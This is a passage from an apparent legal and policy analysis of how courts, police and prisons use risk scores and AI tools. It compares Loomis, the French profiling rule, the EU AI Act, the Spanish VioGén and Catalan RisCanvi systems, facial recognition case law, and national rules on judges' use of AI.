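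It did so mainly because it found that the score had carried "little or no weight". The sentencing transcript partly supported this finding, since the judge had discussed the gravity of the crime, Loomis's character and the need to protect the public. At a later hearing on Loomis's challenge, the judge also said that without COMPAS the sentence "would have been exactly the same". He may well have been sincere, but the war crimes experiment suggested that people are bad at identifying what influenced them, and a judge defending his own sentence has a reason to believe that the score made no difference.

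Two justices who agreed with the result would have drawn the line more sharply. Patience Roggensack wrote that a judge may "consider" COMPAS but not "rely" on it, since relying on something means depending on it. The definition is clear, but an appeal court would still have to determine which the judge had done. Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's relevance, strengths and weaknesses on the record, so just listing other factors would not be enough. She also admitted that her court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had refused Northpointe's request to submit a brief, then asked both sides how the tool worked and received few answers.

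### The French rule

France had a stricter rule decades before COMPAS. Under the current wording of its 1978 data protection act, when a judicial decision involves assessing a person's conduct, the court may not base it on automated processing of personal data meant to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The rule covers both criminal and civil courts.

The original act was stricter about judges' decisions than about others. It barred public bodies and companies from using an automated personality profile as the *sole* basis for judging someone's behaviour, but left out "sole" in the sentence about judges. The omission is probably deliberate. If so, a French judge cannot defend a decision based partly on a profile by pointing to other grounds that support it. Using a score to corroborate a conclusion, as the judge in Loomis said he did, would then be unlawful in France.

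The French rule is less clear on whether the judge may look at a score at all. "Basis" could cover anything that contributed to the decision, or only a ground the decision needs in order to stand. The first reading is more convincing, because the second would bring the rule close to Loomis and make the omission of the word "sole" almost pointless.

The rule is also narrow because it covers only automated processing that evaluates someone's personality. Software that drafts a judgment on a cancelled flight or searches for precedents does not do this. A psychiatrist's opinion is not automated processing, even if it is less reliable than a score. The case is harder when a psychiatrist runs a scoring tool and presents its result as a professional opinion. A strict court would examine how the psychiatrist reached the opinion, but it could discover the problem only if someone disclosed the tool.

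### One judge, a hundred hearings

Suppose a family judge hears 100 applications for orders that bar someone from the family home because of alleged violence. A private company uses its own database to give the court a score for how likely each person is to become violent. The court calls the score advisory. The score is high in 40 cases and low in 60. The judge follows it in 95 cases, making the order when it is high and refusing it when it is low, and departs from it in the other five. Her reasons are always the same two lines, which say that "having regard to all the circumstances, including the risk assessment", an order is or is not necessary. Because these cases are civil, the GDPR applies directly. The Loomis test concerns sentencing, so it has to be applied by analogy.

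Under SCHUFA, the company would probably be the one making the decision. How often the judge followed high scores is better evidence of this than the figure of 95, because the people with high scores are the ones with reason to complain. All 40 of them had to leave their homes if the five departures all concerned low scores, but only 35 (87.5%) did if the departures all concerned high scores. In the second case, the company could argue that this is not "almost all". A litigant needs these figures for many hearings besides her own, and she is unlikely to have them. The company may not know what the judge ordered, and the court may refuse to release data that would show how one judge decides.

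The figures also don't show how much the score influenced the judge. She and the software may both give weight to earlier assaults, so she might have reached the matching result in 90 of the 100 hearings without seeing any scores. In that case, the score raised agreement by only five hearings. If she would have matched it in 60, the score raised agreement by 35. Telling these cases apart would require comparing her decisions with and without the score, as researchers do when they measure how often judges follow advice. The CJEU did not ask for such a comparison in SCHUFA, but a company defending itself probably would.

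Under Loomis, an appeal court would look at the record of a single hearing. The litigant would have to show by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on the score improperly. The judge could reply that she would have made the same order anyway, and a pattern across 99 other hearings would hardly disprove that. Her order would still probably be overturned, because she has to name factors that independently support it, and she names none by citing "all the circumstances". Two lines mentioning a broken arm in March and a threat in April might be enough, and the judge in Loomis used hardly more words to rule out probation.

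The French rule requires no evidence about the other hearings and no guess about what the judge would otherwise have done. A judge who bases an order on alleged violence is assessing a person's conduct, and a forecast of violence very likely evaluates their personality. If the judge follows the score and uses the phrase "including the risk assessment", she comes close to admitting that the score was a basis for the order. If she leaves the phrase out, the litigant has to prove this by other means, and the best evidence may again be the pattern of 95 in 100. The French rule is the strictest, so it gives judges the most reason not to mention the software. It works best alongside a duty to tell the parties about any use of AI, as CEPEJ recommends.

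The tests differ further if the facts change slightly. If the judge wrote ten careful pages each time but still followed the score in 95 hearings, she would most likely satisfy Loomis, while the company could still fall under SCHUFA. If she followed a score only once and wrote the same two lines, SCHUFA would be of little help to the litigant, who could still challenge the order under both Loomis and the French rule.

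## What does human control mean for police and prosecutors?

By the time a criminal case reaches a judge, police officers and prosecutors have already decided whom to stop, whom to charge and which victims to protect. If a risk score influenced those decisions, the judge can disregard it only after they have taken effect. In some cases, no judge gets that chance, such as when the police send a woman home with little protection because software rated her risk as low. A score can also reach the court in the police file, where it looks like one more fact about the case.

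Officers and prosecutors therefore need the freedom to depart from an output as much as judges do, but the law protects it less. CEPEJ's rule that outputs never bind judges rests on judicial independence. A police officer works in a chain of command, and a superior can normally order her to follow an output. Prosecutors often have more independence than police but less than judges. In 2019 the CJEU held that German prosecutors were not independent enough to issue European arrest warrants, because justice ministers could give them instructions in individual cases. For both professions, user control depends mostly on data protection law, the AI Act and the instructions that come with each tool.

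### Automated decisions and predicted crimes

Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive is the counterpart of the GDPR's Article 22 for criminal matters. It requires EU countries to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. Only EU or national law can create an exception, whereas the GDPR also allows consent to justify one. That law must give the person at least the right to human intervention. Article 11 also bans profiling that discriminates against people on the basis of sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health. Since the two articles use similar wording, the SCHUFA ruling could apply to police scores by analogy.

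The AI Act prohibits one police use of AI even if a human makes the decision. Article 5(1)(d) bans using an AI system to predict, based solely on profiling or personality traits, whether a person will commit a crime. The legislators explain in a recital that the presumption of innocence requires the authorities to judge people on what they have actually done. Software that scored every resident of a district by age, address and debts to find future burglars would break this rule.

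The ban does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts linked to the crime. The European Commission explains in its draft guidelines that there must already be a reasonable suspicion. A detective who has a suspect's fingerprints from a burgled house may therefore use AI to help assess the suspect's role in the burglary.

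Many of the uses that escape the ban are high-risk. Point 6 of the EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists five, and the Commission's draft gives examples of each:

- (a) Assessing the risk that someone will become a victim of crime, as domestic violence scores do.
- (b) Lie detection, for instance by analysing facial expressions during an interrogation.
- (c) Evaluating the reliability of evidence, such as whether a video is a deepfake.
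- (d) Assessing the risk that someone will offend or reoffend. One example is a score that the police calculate for a detained young suspect before deciding what to do with him.
- (e) Profiling people to detect, investigate or prosecute crimes, for instance to pick out possible suspects from witnesses' descriptions.

Prosecutors, prisons, probation services and criminal courts all count as law enforcement authorities here. A tool that only checks whether a probation officer has filled in every field of a risk form can be exempt, but a tool that produces the risk score cannot.

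The exception to the ban fits the detective better than it fits reoffending scores. It refers to involvement in a criminal activity, which suggests a crime that someone has already committed. In the draft, the Commission also applies it to prisoners and people on probation, reasoning that their convictions are verifiable facts. But a conviction for one burglary does not show that the person will commit another, and the forecast may still come entirely from a profile. On the Commission's reading, the ban depends more on whom the authorities score than on how they calculate the score.

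Neither the ban nor point 6 covers software that predicts where crimes will happen, as long as it does not profile individuals. If officers go to a woman's street because the software predicted crime there, and then stop her, neither provision protects her.

### How VioGén rates the risk to a victim

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since July 2007 to estimate the risk that a woman who has suffered violence from a partner or former partner will be attacked again. By January 2025 it had handled more than 831,500 women and 7.1 million assessments. These figures come from the Spanish Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which contains the protocol for the current version, VioGén-2.

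The officer investigating the case fills in a form of risk indicators, answering "yes", "no" or "not known" to each. The indicators cover current and past violence, the aggressor, the victim, her children and any aggravating circumstances. The victim never fills in the form herself, and the officer is supposed to check her account against other sources, such as the aggressor, witnesses and relatives. The police must complete an assessment before the victim leaves the station, but they have up to 72 hours to improve it.

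The software then combines the answers and assigns one of four levels: low, medium, high or extreme. It does not learn from new cases or adjust its own cut-off points. Each level comes with protective measures that the police must apply immediately. The level also sets the deadline for reassessments: 72 hours for extreme, a week for high, 30 days for medium, and 60 or 90 days for low, depending on whether court measures are in force.

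Under the VioGén protocol, the officer makes the final decision. She may raise the risk level if she sees signs of danger that the form does not capture, but she may not lower it. VioGén's output is therefore non-binding only when an officer wants to raise the level. An officer who is sure that "high" is an exaggeration must still apply the measures for high risk, although she can correct a wrong answer on the form or wait for the next reassessment.

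This one-way rule is defensible because a missing patrol can lead to a death, whereas an unnecessary one wastes police time. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, a study she coordinated at the University of Valencia, sees no human rights problem in so many false alarms at the police stage, because protecting women hardly restricts the rights of the men they accuse.

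### How often officers change the level

*The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by the algorithm-auditing organisation Eticas, reports that officers leave the system's score unchanged in 95% of cases. Eticas concluded that officers treat the score as more than a recommendation. It had no access to VioGén's data and took the figure from a 2014 study. Spanish officials also said that officers accept the score about 95% of the time in a New York Times investigation, which The Star reprinted as *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Either officers' behaviour barely changed in those ten years, or people were still repeating the 2014 figure.

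A high acceptance rate is partly to be expected, because the software calculates the level from the officer's own answers. It would be more useful to know whether officers raised the level in the right 5% of cases. Eticas also cites earlier research suggesting that officers question the score less when their workload grows. If so, they are least likely to override the score when mistakes on the form are most likely.

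The New York Times found that 55 of the 98 women in a judicial review who were killed after VioGén assessed them had scores of negligible or low risk. This does not prove that officers should have overridden those scores. If most women are in the lower categories, many of the killings will be too, even though the risk to each woman is small. Martínez Garay also asks critics to be cautious, because killings are so rare that any attempt to predict them produces many false alarms. But according to the Interior Ministry, 14% of the women rated low risk and 8% of those rated negligible risk reported being harmed again. The power to raise the risk level is meant for women like these, but officers seldom used it.

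The Spanish Ministry of Territorial Policy and Democratic Memory's *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (2025) reports that VioGén-2 replaced the old system in October 2024, and quotes an official who said that its new indicators and better calibrated algorithms reduce the risk of error. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the government announced the overhaul in January 2025 after questions about the system's effectiveness. The new protocol took effect that summer and abolished the "negligible" risk level because some women in that category had later suffered serious assaults. This may make officers more alert, since the lowest label no longer suggests that there is nothing to worry about. The 95% figure predates these changes, so it does not show how officers treat the new version.

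### What the judge receives

VioGén automatically produces a report for the judge and the prosecutor, with the risk level and every answer on the form. If the answers suggest that the case could become lethal, the report includes a warning and a recommendation for further assessment at the court. This is a good use of software because it leads to more human judgment instead of replacing it. The answers also let the judge see what the officer did not know.

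The rule for later reassessments is worse, because the police send a new result to the court only if the risk level has gone up. A judge could therefore decide on a restraining order with a "high" rating from March in the file, even though the police lowered it to "medium" in April. Each rule that favours caution makes sense for the police, but together they skew the judge's information towards higher risk.

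Martínez Garay and her colleagues found that the great majority of women rated low risk are not assaulted later, but neither are many of those rated high or extreme risk. Police protection probably kept some of these higher-risk women safe. Other high ratings were false alarms, which the designers accepted in order to miss fewer real dangers. The researchers therefore warn courts against automatically using the risk levels to justify restrictions on the accused, such as an order to stay away from his home. When their research ended in November 2022, they had not found courts doing this as a general practice, although judges could already take the level into account.

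The Basque police use a different tool, EPV-R, which has 20 questions and a maximum score of 48. Its results go to the judge as evidence in every case, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, so judges have to weigh their own view of the risk against the score.

It is uncertain whether the AI Act's rules on human oversight will apply to VioGén. Martínez Garay's study argues that neither VioGén nor RisCanvi is AI in the Act's sense, because they do not adapt after deployment. That reason is unconvincing, since the Act's definition says only that an AI system "may" adapt. The classification depends more on whether the software infers its results or just applies rules that people wrote. The European Commission calls domestic violence scores a "classic example" of point 6(a), but the point covers them only if an AI system produces them. If VioGén is AI, its one-way rule will be hard to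 reconcile with Article 14(4), under which overseers must be able to disregard or reverse an output. If it isn't, Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive still applies, since it covers automated processing of any kind. A woman could argue that a low level which officers almost never change is in effect an automated decision about her protection. The police would answer that an officer investigated the case, filled in the form and could have raised the level.

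### RisCanvi in Catalonia's prisons

At the other end of the criminal process, the Catalan prison service has used RisCanvi since 2009, according to Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice*. RisCanvi scores each inmate on 43 risk factors, such as education, history of violence and addiction, and it affected about 7,713 people as of 2022, as Euronews (2024) reports.

The professionals who assess an inmate do not have to agree with RisCanvi, but their evaluation matches it in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. That is too vague to compare with VioGén's 95% agreement. A Spanish police officer who accepts a VioGén score that is too high gives a woman protection she may not need, whereas a Catalan prison professional who accepts a RisCanvi score that is too high may keep a man locked up.

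Prison boards classify inmates, and judges review the boards' decisions. Martínez Garay's study found that prosecutors in these reviews tend to give great weight to a medium or high risk rating without considering its limits. The study looked only at the scale for violent reoffending, which was fairly good at identifying low-risk inmates but much worse at identifying dangerous ones.

An example shows how both can be true. The Catalan government told the newspaper Ara in early 2025 that RisCanvi's level of success is between 75% and 80%. Suppose this means that the tool correctly classifies 80% of the people who will reoffend violently and 80% of those who won't. Suppose also that 100 of 1,000 people leaving prison will reoffend violently. RisCanvi would give a high rating to 80 of those 100 and to 180 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 260 people rated high, or 31%, would reoffend violently.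 Of the 740 rated low, 20 would, which is less than 3%. A prosecutor who treats "high" as a finding that an inmate is dangerous would be wrong about more than two thirds of the people rated high.

According to the study, the people in charge of RisCanvi appear to understand this, and to use low ratings to ease an inmate's conditions without automatically making them harsher after a high one. The study calls for clear rules to this effect and for judges to be told about the problem too. The Catalan government says an external audit it commissioned in 2023 found the tool's predictions robust. The government was planning to recalibrate the algorithm during 2025.

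Professionals can also gain from such a tool. Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*, asked people to predict who would return to prison within two years, then let them revise their answers after seeing a prediction from a machine-learning version of RisCanvi. The revisions made every group slightly more accurate, and participants with relevant training did better than members of the public recruited online. In group discussions, professionals who use RisCanvi rejected full automation but valued the tool for training, consistency and double-checking difficult cases. No prisoner's freedom depended on the answers, so participants had less reason to be cautious than a real prison board.

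### Is an officer's check enough?

Facial recognition suggests a possible identity, which a person can check by comparing two faces. Article 14(5) of the AI Act sets a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance by comparing their faces or other features with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception could remove much of the rule's value, because these are the fields where a false match can do the most harm.

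A country that drops the second check must still keep the first, because the Act separately forbids the police to take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the output of such a system. For live identification in public places, this rule is in Article 5, which also bans most such uses by the police and requires prior authorisation for the rest, except in urgent cases. For searches of recorded images, the rule is in Article 26 and so, like Article 14(5), will apply only from December 2027.

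*R (Bridges) v South Wales Police*, decided by the Court of Appeal of England and Wales in 2020, is a good test of what one officer's check can achieve. Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged the force's use of live facial recognition in Cardiff after he had been near the cameras while shopping in 2017 and at a protest in 2018. The software compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. If it found a likely match, an officer compared the two images and decided whether anyone should approach the person.

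Bridges won on three grounds, and the officer's check of each match remedied none of them. The first was that the force's rules left too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras. By the time an officer looks at a match, someone has already made those choices and the cameras have scanned everyone in view. The second was that the force's data protection assessment wrongly assumed that the system did not infringe the right to privacy.

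The third ground concerned the force's equality duty. The force had never taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software made more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities, and the manufacturer kept its training data secret. The force pointed to its human check, but the court replied that people make mistakes too, particularly when they identify faces. The check also could not satisfy the duty for a statistical reason. An officer can prevent a wrongful stop by rejecting a false match, but she cannot tell from a single pair of photographs whether the software picks out innocent Black people more often than innocent white people.

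The court did not reject facial recognition as such, and it found the effect on Bridges's own privacy proportionate. Human verification therefore helps guard against individual errors, but it cannot replace tests of the system or rules on where and against whom the police use it.

British police have since done some of this. In 2022 the College of Policing, which sets professional standards, published national guidance on watchlists and locations. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the software used by the South Wales and London forces. It found no significant difference in errors between ethnic groups when the threshold for declaring a match was strict, but at looser thresholds the software wrongly matched Black people more often. Whoever sets the threshold therefore determines how many matches will be wrong and which groups will be most affected, while officers in the street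 see only the matches.

By the end of 2025 Parliament had passed no statute dedicated to police facial recognition, although the Home Office had opened a consultation on one that December. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the British version of Article 11. It allows the police to make more kinds of solely automated decisions if they provide safeguards, but keeps the strictest limits for decisions that use sensitive data, including biometric data used for identification. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so whether a decision based on a facial recognition match counts as solely automated may depend on how carefully an officer checked the match.

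### Does discretion let bias back in?

An officer who can override a score can use that discretion to discriminate. If the police have no clear instructions on when to intervene, two women in the same danger may receive different risk levels depending on who files their case, according to an audit summary on the AI Incident Database. A formula at least gives the same answers the same score. VioGén's rule that officers may raise a level but not lower it only partly solves this problem, because an officer can still decline to raise the level of a woman he distrusts.

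Prejudice can enter the formula too, because officers supply its data. An officer who doubts a foreign woman's story may answer "no" or "not known" where a colleague would answer "yes". Martínez Garay's study found signs that VioGén protects women born outside Spain less well, though it had little data. It found no harsher treatment of foreigners in RisCanvi, but unusually severe treatment of inmates with mental health problems, addictions or very low incomes. Abolishing the override would leave these problems unsolved and remove the person best placed to notice them in a particular case.

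A better answer is to guide reviewers' discretion. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU considered software that screens air passengers' data for signs of terrorism and serious crime. At least five in six of the people it flagged in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The court required human reviewers to check each match individually and to follow clear, objective criteria, so that they treat passengers alike and do not discriminate.

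Police forces can also require officers to explain their overrides. CEPEJ opposes such a duty for judges because it could threaten their independence, but that reason does not apply to the police. The duty could, however, discourage overrides. Martínez Cristóbal (2026), in *El Estado algorítmico y la abdicación del criterio humano*, argues that officials who depart from VioGén or RisCanvi have to justify themselves in writing and take the blame alone if something goes wrong, whereas an error by the software is treated as a failure of the protocol. This is plausible for a prison board that releases an inmate with a high risk rating. It explains less about VioGén, where officers may only raise the risk level, so those who fear blame should do so often. More likely, they rarely raise it because they trust the score and lack time, since a higher level also means more work for their unit.

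A police force could reduce the deterrent by asking officers for a short reason in every case, even when they accept the score. It could then check whether officers raise the level as often for foreign women as for Spanish women with similar answers. Recording reasons only for overrides would miss the cases where an officer considered raising the level but didn't.

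## What do national laws and codes of judicial ethics tell judges?

The AI Act's duties for court software apply only from December 2027 and only in the EU, so for now most judges have to look to national rules. These range from statutes and binding regulations to codes of ethics and guidance that senior judges write for their colleagues. Nearly all leave the outcome of a case to the judge, as CEPEJ's guidelines do. They differ most on whether AI may draft the reasons for a judgment. Brazil and Spain let a judge work from such a draft, while the courts of Quebec tell judges not to.

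### Statutes and binding regulations

Spain has written into law the principle that an output has no effect until a human adopts it. Royal Decree-Law 6/2023 (BOE, 2023) distinguishes automated actions from assisted ones. In an automated action, a computer carries out a procedural step without human involvement in the individual case. Spanish courts may automate only simple steps that need no legal interpretation, such as numbering pages, issuing certificates or declaring that a judgment has become final. Automating that last step can still cause harm. If the software miscounts the deadline for an appeal, the winner may start to enforce a judgment that the loser could still have challenged.

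In an assisted action, the system produces all or part of a draft that can support a judicial decision. The draft becomes a decision only when the competent person validates the final text, on their own responsibility. If the system drafts a judgment awarding a passenger €250 for a cancelled flight, and the court office mistakenly sends it out before the judge has validated it, the airline owes nothing under that text.

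The decree also requires that the system produce a draft only if the user wants one, and that the user be able to change all of it. A judge who never asks for a draft therefore has no ready-made text to anchor on. But the decree does not specify what validating a draft involves, so a judge who signs after ten seconds meets the validation requirement as fully as one who reads every page of the file.

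Italy's Law 132/2025 instead reserves specific decisions for the magistrate, a term that includes prosecutors in Italy. Under Article 15, whenever courts use AI, the magistrate takes every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and issuing orders. The government's original bill would have limited AI in courts to organising work and searching case law and legal writing. Parliament dropped that limit, so the final law does not clearly exclude an AI draft that proposes an interpretation, as long as the magistrate makes the decision. Article 15 therefore gives the magistrate formal control but leaves it to other rules to make that control effective.

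Many of those rules will come from the Italian Ministry of Justice, which regulates the use of AI to organise and simplify judicial work. Until the AI Act fully applies, the ministry also authorises the systems that ordinary courts test and use. The CCJE was worried about this kind of arrangement.

In Brazil, the National Council of Justice, which supervises the administration of the courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Appendix C*, an Australian comparison of court rules on AI, says the resolution's central principle is that judges may use AI to support their work but remain responsible for the final decision. The resolution sorts uses by risk. Assessing evidence and concluding how the law applies to particular facts are high-risk uses, which courts must audit and monitor. Producing text to help a judge write a decision is low-risk, provided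 that the judge supervises the work, gives the instructions and settles the final version.

A draft judgment in a flight case seems to belong in both groups, because it is a supporting text that also applies the law to the facts. The requirement that the judge give instructions probably separates the two groups. If the judge tells the software to reject the airline's defence because the storm had passed two hours before departure, she has applied the law herself and the software only writes it up. If she uploads the file and asks for a judgment, the software has drawn the conclusion.

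The resolution also bars courts from using as grounds for a decision any system that evaluates people's personality or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending. A Brazilian judge therefore could not cite a COMPAS score among the reasons for a sentence, as the judge in Loomis did. Brazil's rule is similar to France's in this respect.

### Deriving the duty from judicial ethics

Most codes of judicial ethics are older than today's AI and do not mention it. The most influential international code is the Bangalore Principles of Judicial Conduct, which a group of senior judges drew up in 2002. Many countries have modeled their own codes on it. Its six values are independence, impartiality, integrity, propriety, equality, and competence and diligence.

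A duty not to delegate decisions to AI follows most directly from judicial independence. A judge must decide from her own assessment of the facts and a conscientious understanding of the law, free of any outside influence. If she adopts a program's assessment without making one herself, she breaks this rule even if nobody pressured her and the program was right. The Principles also require judges to be independent of their colleagues in decisions they have to make alone, so a judge can hardly let a software company decide her case when she may not let even an experienced colleague do so.

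Competence and diligence also require judges to maintain the knowledge and skills they need for the job. A judge fails to do this if she uses a drafting tool without knowing that it processes only the passenger's claim and not the airline's reply. But diligence also includes delivering judgments reasonably promptly, which favours using software that saves time. The Principles therefore support a ban on handing over the decision, but they do not settle which tasks are part of deciding. Textbooks and the parties' lawyers also influence judges, and this is compatible with the Principles if the judge still makes her own assessment after consulting them.

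In its guidelines on AI, the Canadian Judicial Council (2024) says that judges should never delegate their decision-making authority to AI. Judges could delegate too much long before AI existed, and the Council cites a statement on delegating authority from the 2019 annual report of the New York commission that disciplines judges. In Canadian Lawyer's survey of the country's courts, *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*, eleven courts said that the guidelines' principles shape how their judges approach generative AI.

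American courts have mostly applied their existing codes in the same way. eDiscovery Today's *Judicious Judge's Guide* (2026) describes how four judges and a law professor based their guide to generative AI on the American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct. New York's courts require any use of AI to comply with the state's rules on judicial conduct, according to CADE's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use*. This approach lets a disciplinary body act without waiting for a new rule, but it leaves judges to work out alone whether asking a chatbot to reorganise their reasons counts as delegation.

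Article 16 of the Code of Judicial Ethics that Ukraine's Congress of Judges adopted in September 2024 allows a judge to use AI if this does not affect the judge's independence and fairness, does not concern the assessment of evidence or the process of making the decision, and does not break the law. Two of these terms are hard to apply. A summary of a witness's testimony arguably concerns the assessment of evidence, since a judge who reads only the summary will judge the witness by it. Whether AI may draft the reasons depends on whether writing them is part of "the process of making the decision", and other countries disagree on that question.

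### Spain's instruction and its sanctions

Spain's judicial council went further by making its rules enforceable through discipline. On 28 January 2026, the Consejo General del Poder Judicial adopted *Instrucción 2/2026, sobre la utilización de sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, which applies to judges' use of AI in their judicial work. According to Universidad de los Andes' *Instruction on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, judges may use only systems that the competent authorities provide and the council can audit, must keep effective control, and can be disciplined if they do not comply.

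*European Courts Draw Hard Line* (The Portugal Post, 2026) reports that in Spain, AI may not issue rulings, assess evidence or apply the law without "real, conscious, and effective" human supervision. Judges must personally and critically review any AI text before it goes into a court document, and they may not upload case files to outside commercial platforms. Because the first rule bans only unsupervised use, it is less strict than Ukraine's code. A Spanish judge may apparently let an official system analyse evidence if she supervises it properly, whereas a Ukrainian judge may not use AI to analyse evidence at all.

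Spanish law forbids the General Council of the Judiciary to instruct judges on how to interpret or apply the law, because that would interfere with their independence. An instruction about which software judges may use is easier to defend, because it does not tell them how to decide a case. But the body that chooses the software also chooses which search results appear first, so choosing software is not completely separate from influencing how judges apply the law.

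Spain's Organic Law on the Judiciary sets out the offences themselves. The council's disciplinary panel has already fined a judge €1,000 for revealing case data outside official channels when he used ChatGPT on a draft ruling. The panel found that he had used the chatbot as an aid and not as a substitute for judging, and rejected the disciplinary prosecutor's proposal to suspend him for 15 days for unacceptable ignorance. The case suggests that confidentiality will be the easiest part of such rules to enforce, because an upload leaves a trace, while a panel can seldom prove that a judge did not think hard enough about a draft.

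In an opinion of April 2026, Portugal's judicial council, the Conselho Superior da Magistratura (2026), lists Spain's instruction among the recommendations of its counterparts abroad, though in Spain it is more than a recommendation. The Spanish government plans to make a department of Spain's judicial council the market surveillance authority for high-risk court AI. That would meet the CCJE's demand for supervision within the judiciary, but the same body would then supply some of the tools, discipline the people who use them and check compliance with the AI Act.

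### Guidance from the courts

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) sets the policy that AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, issued it in October 2026. The statement prohibits AI from determining outcomes or displacing the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, as Scottish Legal News' *England* reports. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access disabled. The responsible judge must review, verify and approve "every AI output used in judicial work", as quoted in Rose's *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (2026).

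The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) complements the statement with more practical advice. It accepts AI for summarising long texts, but adds that judges "must always read the underlying documents". A judge who does so will find the airline's weather report in the file even if the summary omits it. The requirement also reduces the time that a summary can save. A judge with a 400-page file must still read all of it, although a summary may help her when she returns to the case three weeks later.

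The official position on legal research is less settled. The guidance does not recommend using AI to find law that a judge cannot verify independently, although AI may help remind her of cases she would recognise. In June 2026, however, the Ministry of Justice planned to test AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which tries serious crimes, and Scottish Legal News lists legal research among the assistants' tasks. The plan is compatible with the guidance if the assistants search reliable legal databases, since the guidance mainly warns about public chatbots. In *Courts*, the justice minister Sackman (2025) told Parliament that judges already had secure versions of Microsoft Copilot by November 2025. Secure tools protect the parties' data but can still invent precedents.

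The plan also shows why it matters who approves the tools, since the ministry is part of the government, which has an interest in faster trials. Under the position statement, a steering group chaired by the lead AI judge must assess a new product or use before it goes ahead. This gives the judiciary a say that Italian law does not clearly guarantee.

Quebec's four levels of court adopted much stricter guidelines in August 2026, a few months after a newspaper reported that a Quebec judgment cited non-existent cases. The Cour supérieure du Québec's *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* describes judging as an exclusively human act. Most of the text consists of recommendations, but it prohibits judges from using generative AI if the purpose or the effect is to determine the legal outcome, assess credibility, interpret disputed facts or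 their relevance, or formulate the reasons for a decision. Because the prohibition covers effect as well as purpose, a judge who only wanted a summary still violates it if the summary ends up determining which facts count.

Judges may use AI only for narrow tasks. It may correct the language of texts the judge has written or translate them, but not draft judgments. It may also build a chronology from facts the judge has already identified, find information in a particular document, and produce a strictly descriptive summary. The courts distinguish descriptive selection, which reproduces who said what and in which order, from normative selection, which picks out what is relevant, decisive or credible, and they allow AI to do only the first. The distinction is clear at the extremes but not in between, because every summary leaves something out, and leaving out even a trivial detail is a judgment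 about its relevance.

With an optional checklist in the annex, judges can check whether they formed their own analysis before opening the tool, kept a record of it, and could reject any suggestion without having to justify the rejection. Judges can lose control of a decision by anchoring on the tool's output. The checklist addresses this directly, while a general duty to remain responsible does not. But the courts stress that the checklist has no normative force.

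The guidelines are surprisingly cautious, given that one of the four courts had just tested AI with its own judges. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) describes how 22 volunteer judges tried nine AI assistants from December 2025 to March 2026. The assistants revised and translated text and searched legal codes. They were not authorised to draft judgments or interpret the law, and the court's *Artificial intelligence governance framework* ruled out automating legal reasoning from the start. Judges used the writing assistant in 479 of the 893 sessions. Of the 19 judges who answered the final survey, 89% wanted to keep the tools and none reported that AI had influenced a decision.

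These results are encouraging about the assistants' convenience, but they are weak evidence that judges remained independent, because the judges had volunteered and people often do not notice what has influenced them. The court's own tests also found that the assistant meant to check citations had produced an invented result. Halfway through, an update to Microsoft's platform changed how the assistants behaved, so the team had to test everything again. This is a problem for every country that relies on approved tools, because a tool's behavior may change within months of its approval.

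The chief justices say they are cautious partly because each court lacks a secure, authorised AI tool, and they plan to review the guidelines as such tools become available. Their claim that AI cannot replace human judgment does not depend on security, however, so a better tool would probably lead them to allow more minor uses of AI but not its use in writing reasons for judgment.

In India, the High Court of Kerala prohibits using AI for decisions or legal reasoning and tells courts to record each use of an AI tool and how a person verified the result. India's 2026 rules also leave judging to humans, but *Fifty-Seven Million Cases* (rawveg, 2026) reports that more than 56 million cases were pending that June. A backlog of that size is the best practical argument for letting AI draft, since a litigant who waits ten years for a wholly human judgment may not feel protected.

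In December 2025, UNESCO published guidelines on the use of AI in courts worldwide. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* reports that they put human judgment at the centre and cover AI systems from purchase to evaluation. UNESCO intends them as a reference for national rules, not as a single model. In a UNESCO survey, many people working in justice systems already used AI, few had received training, and a strong majority wanted mandatory rules. The guidelines cannot bind judges, because only states and their courts can make rules mandatory for them.

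### The rules compared by task

The texts' general principles all sound alike, so the table compares the texts by what a judge wants to do. In the table, "Spain" combines the 2023 decree with the judicial council's instruction, and "England and Wales" combines the 2025 guidance with the 2026 statement.

| Task | Spain | Italy | Brazil | England and Wales | Quebec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | With official or cleared tools | With tools the ministry authorises | Yes | To recall known law; not recommended for finding new law | Only to find information in a specified source |
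| Summarising | With official or cleared tools | With tools the ministry authorises | Yes | Yes, but the judge must read the documents | Only if strictly descriptive |
| Assessing evidence | Not without effective supervision | Decision reserved to the magistrate | High-risk use | Not in place of the judge | No |
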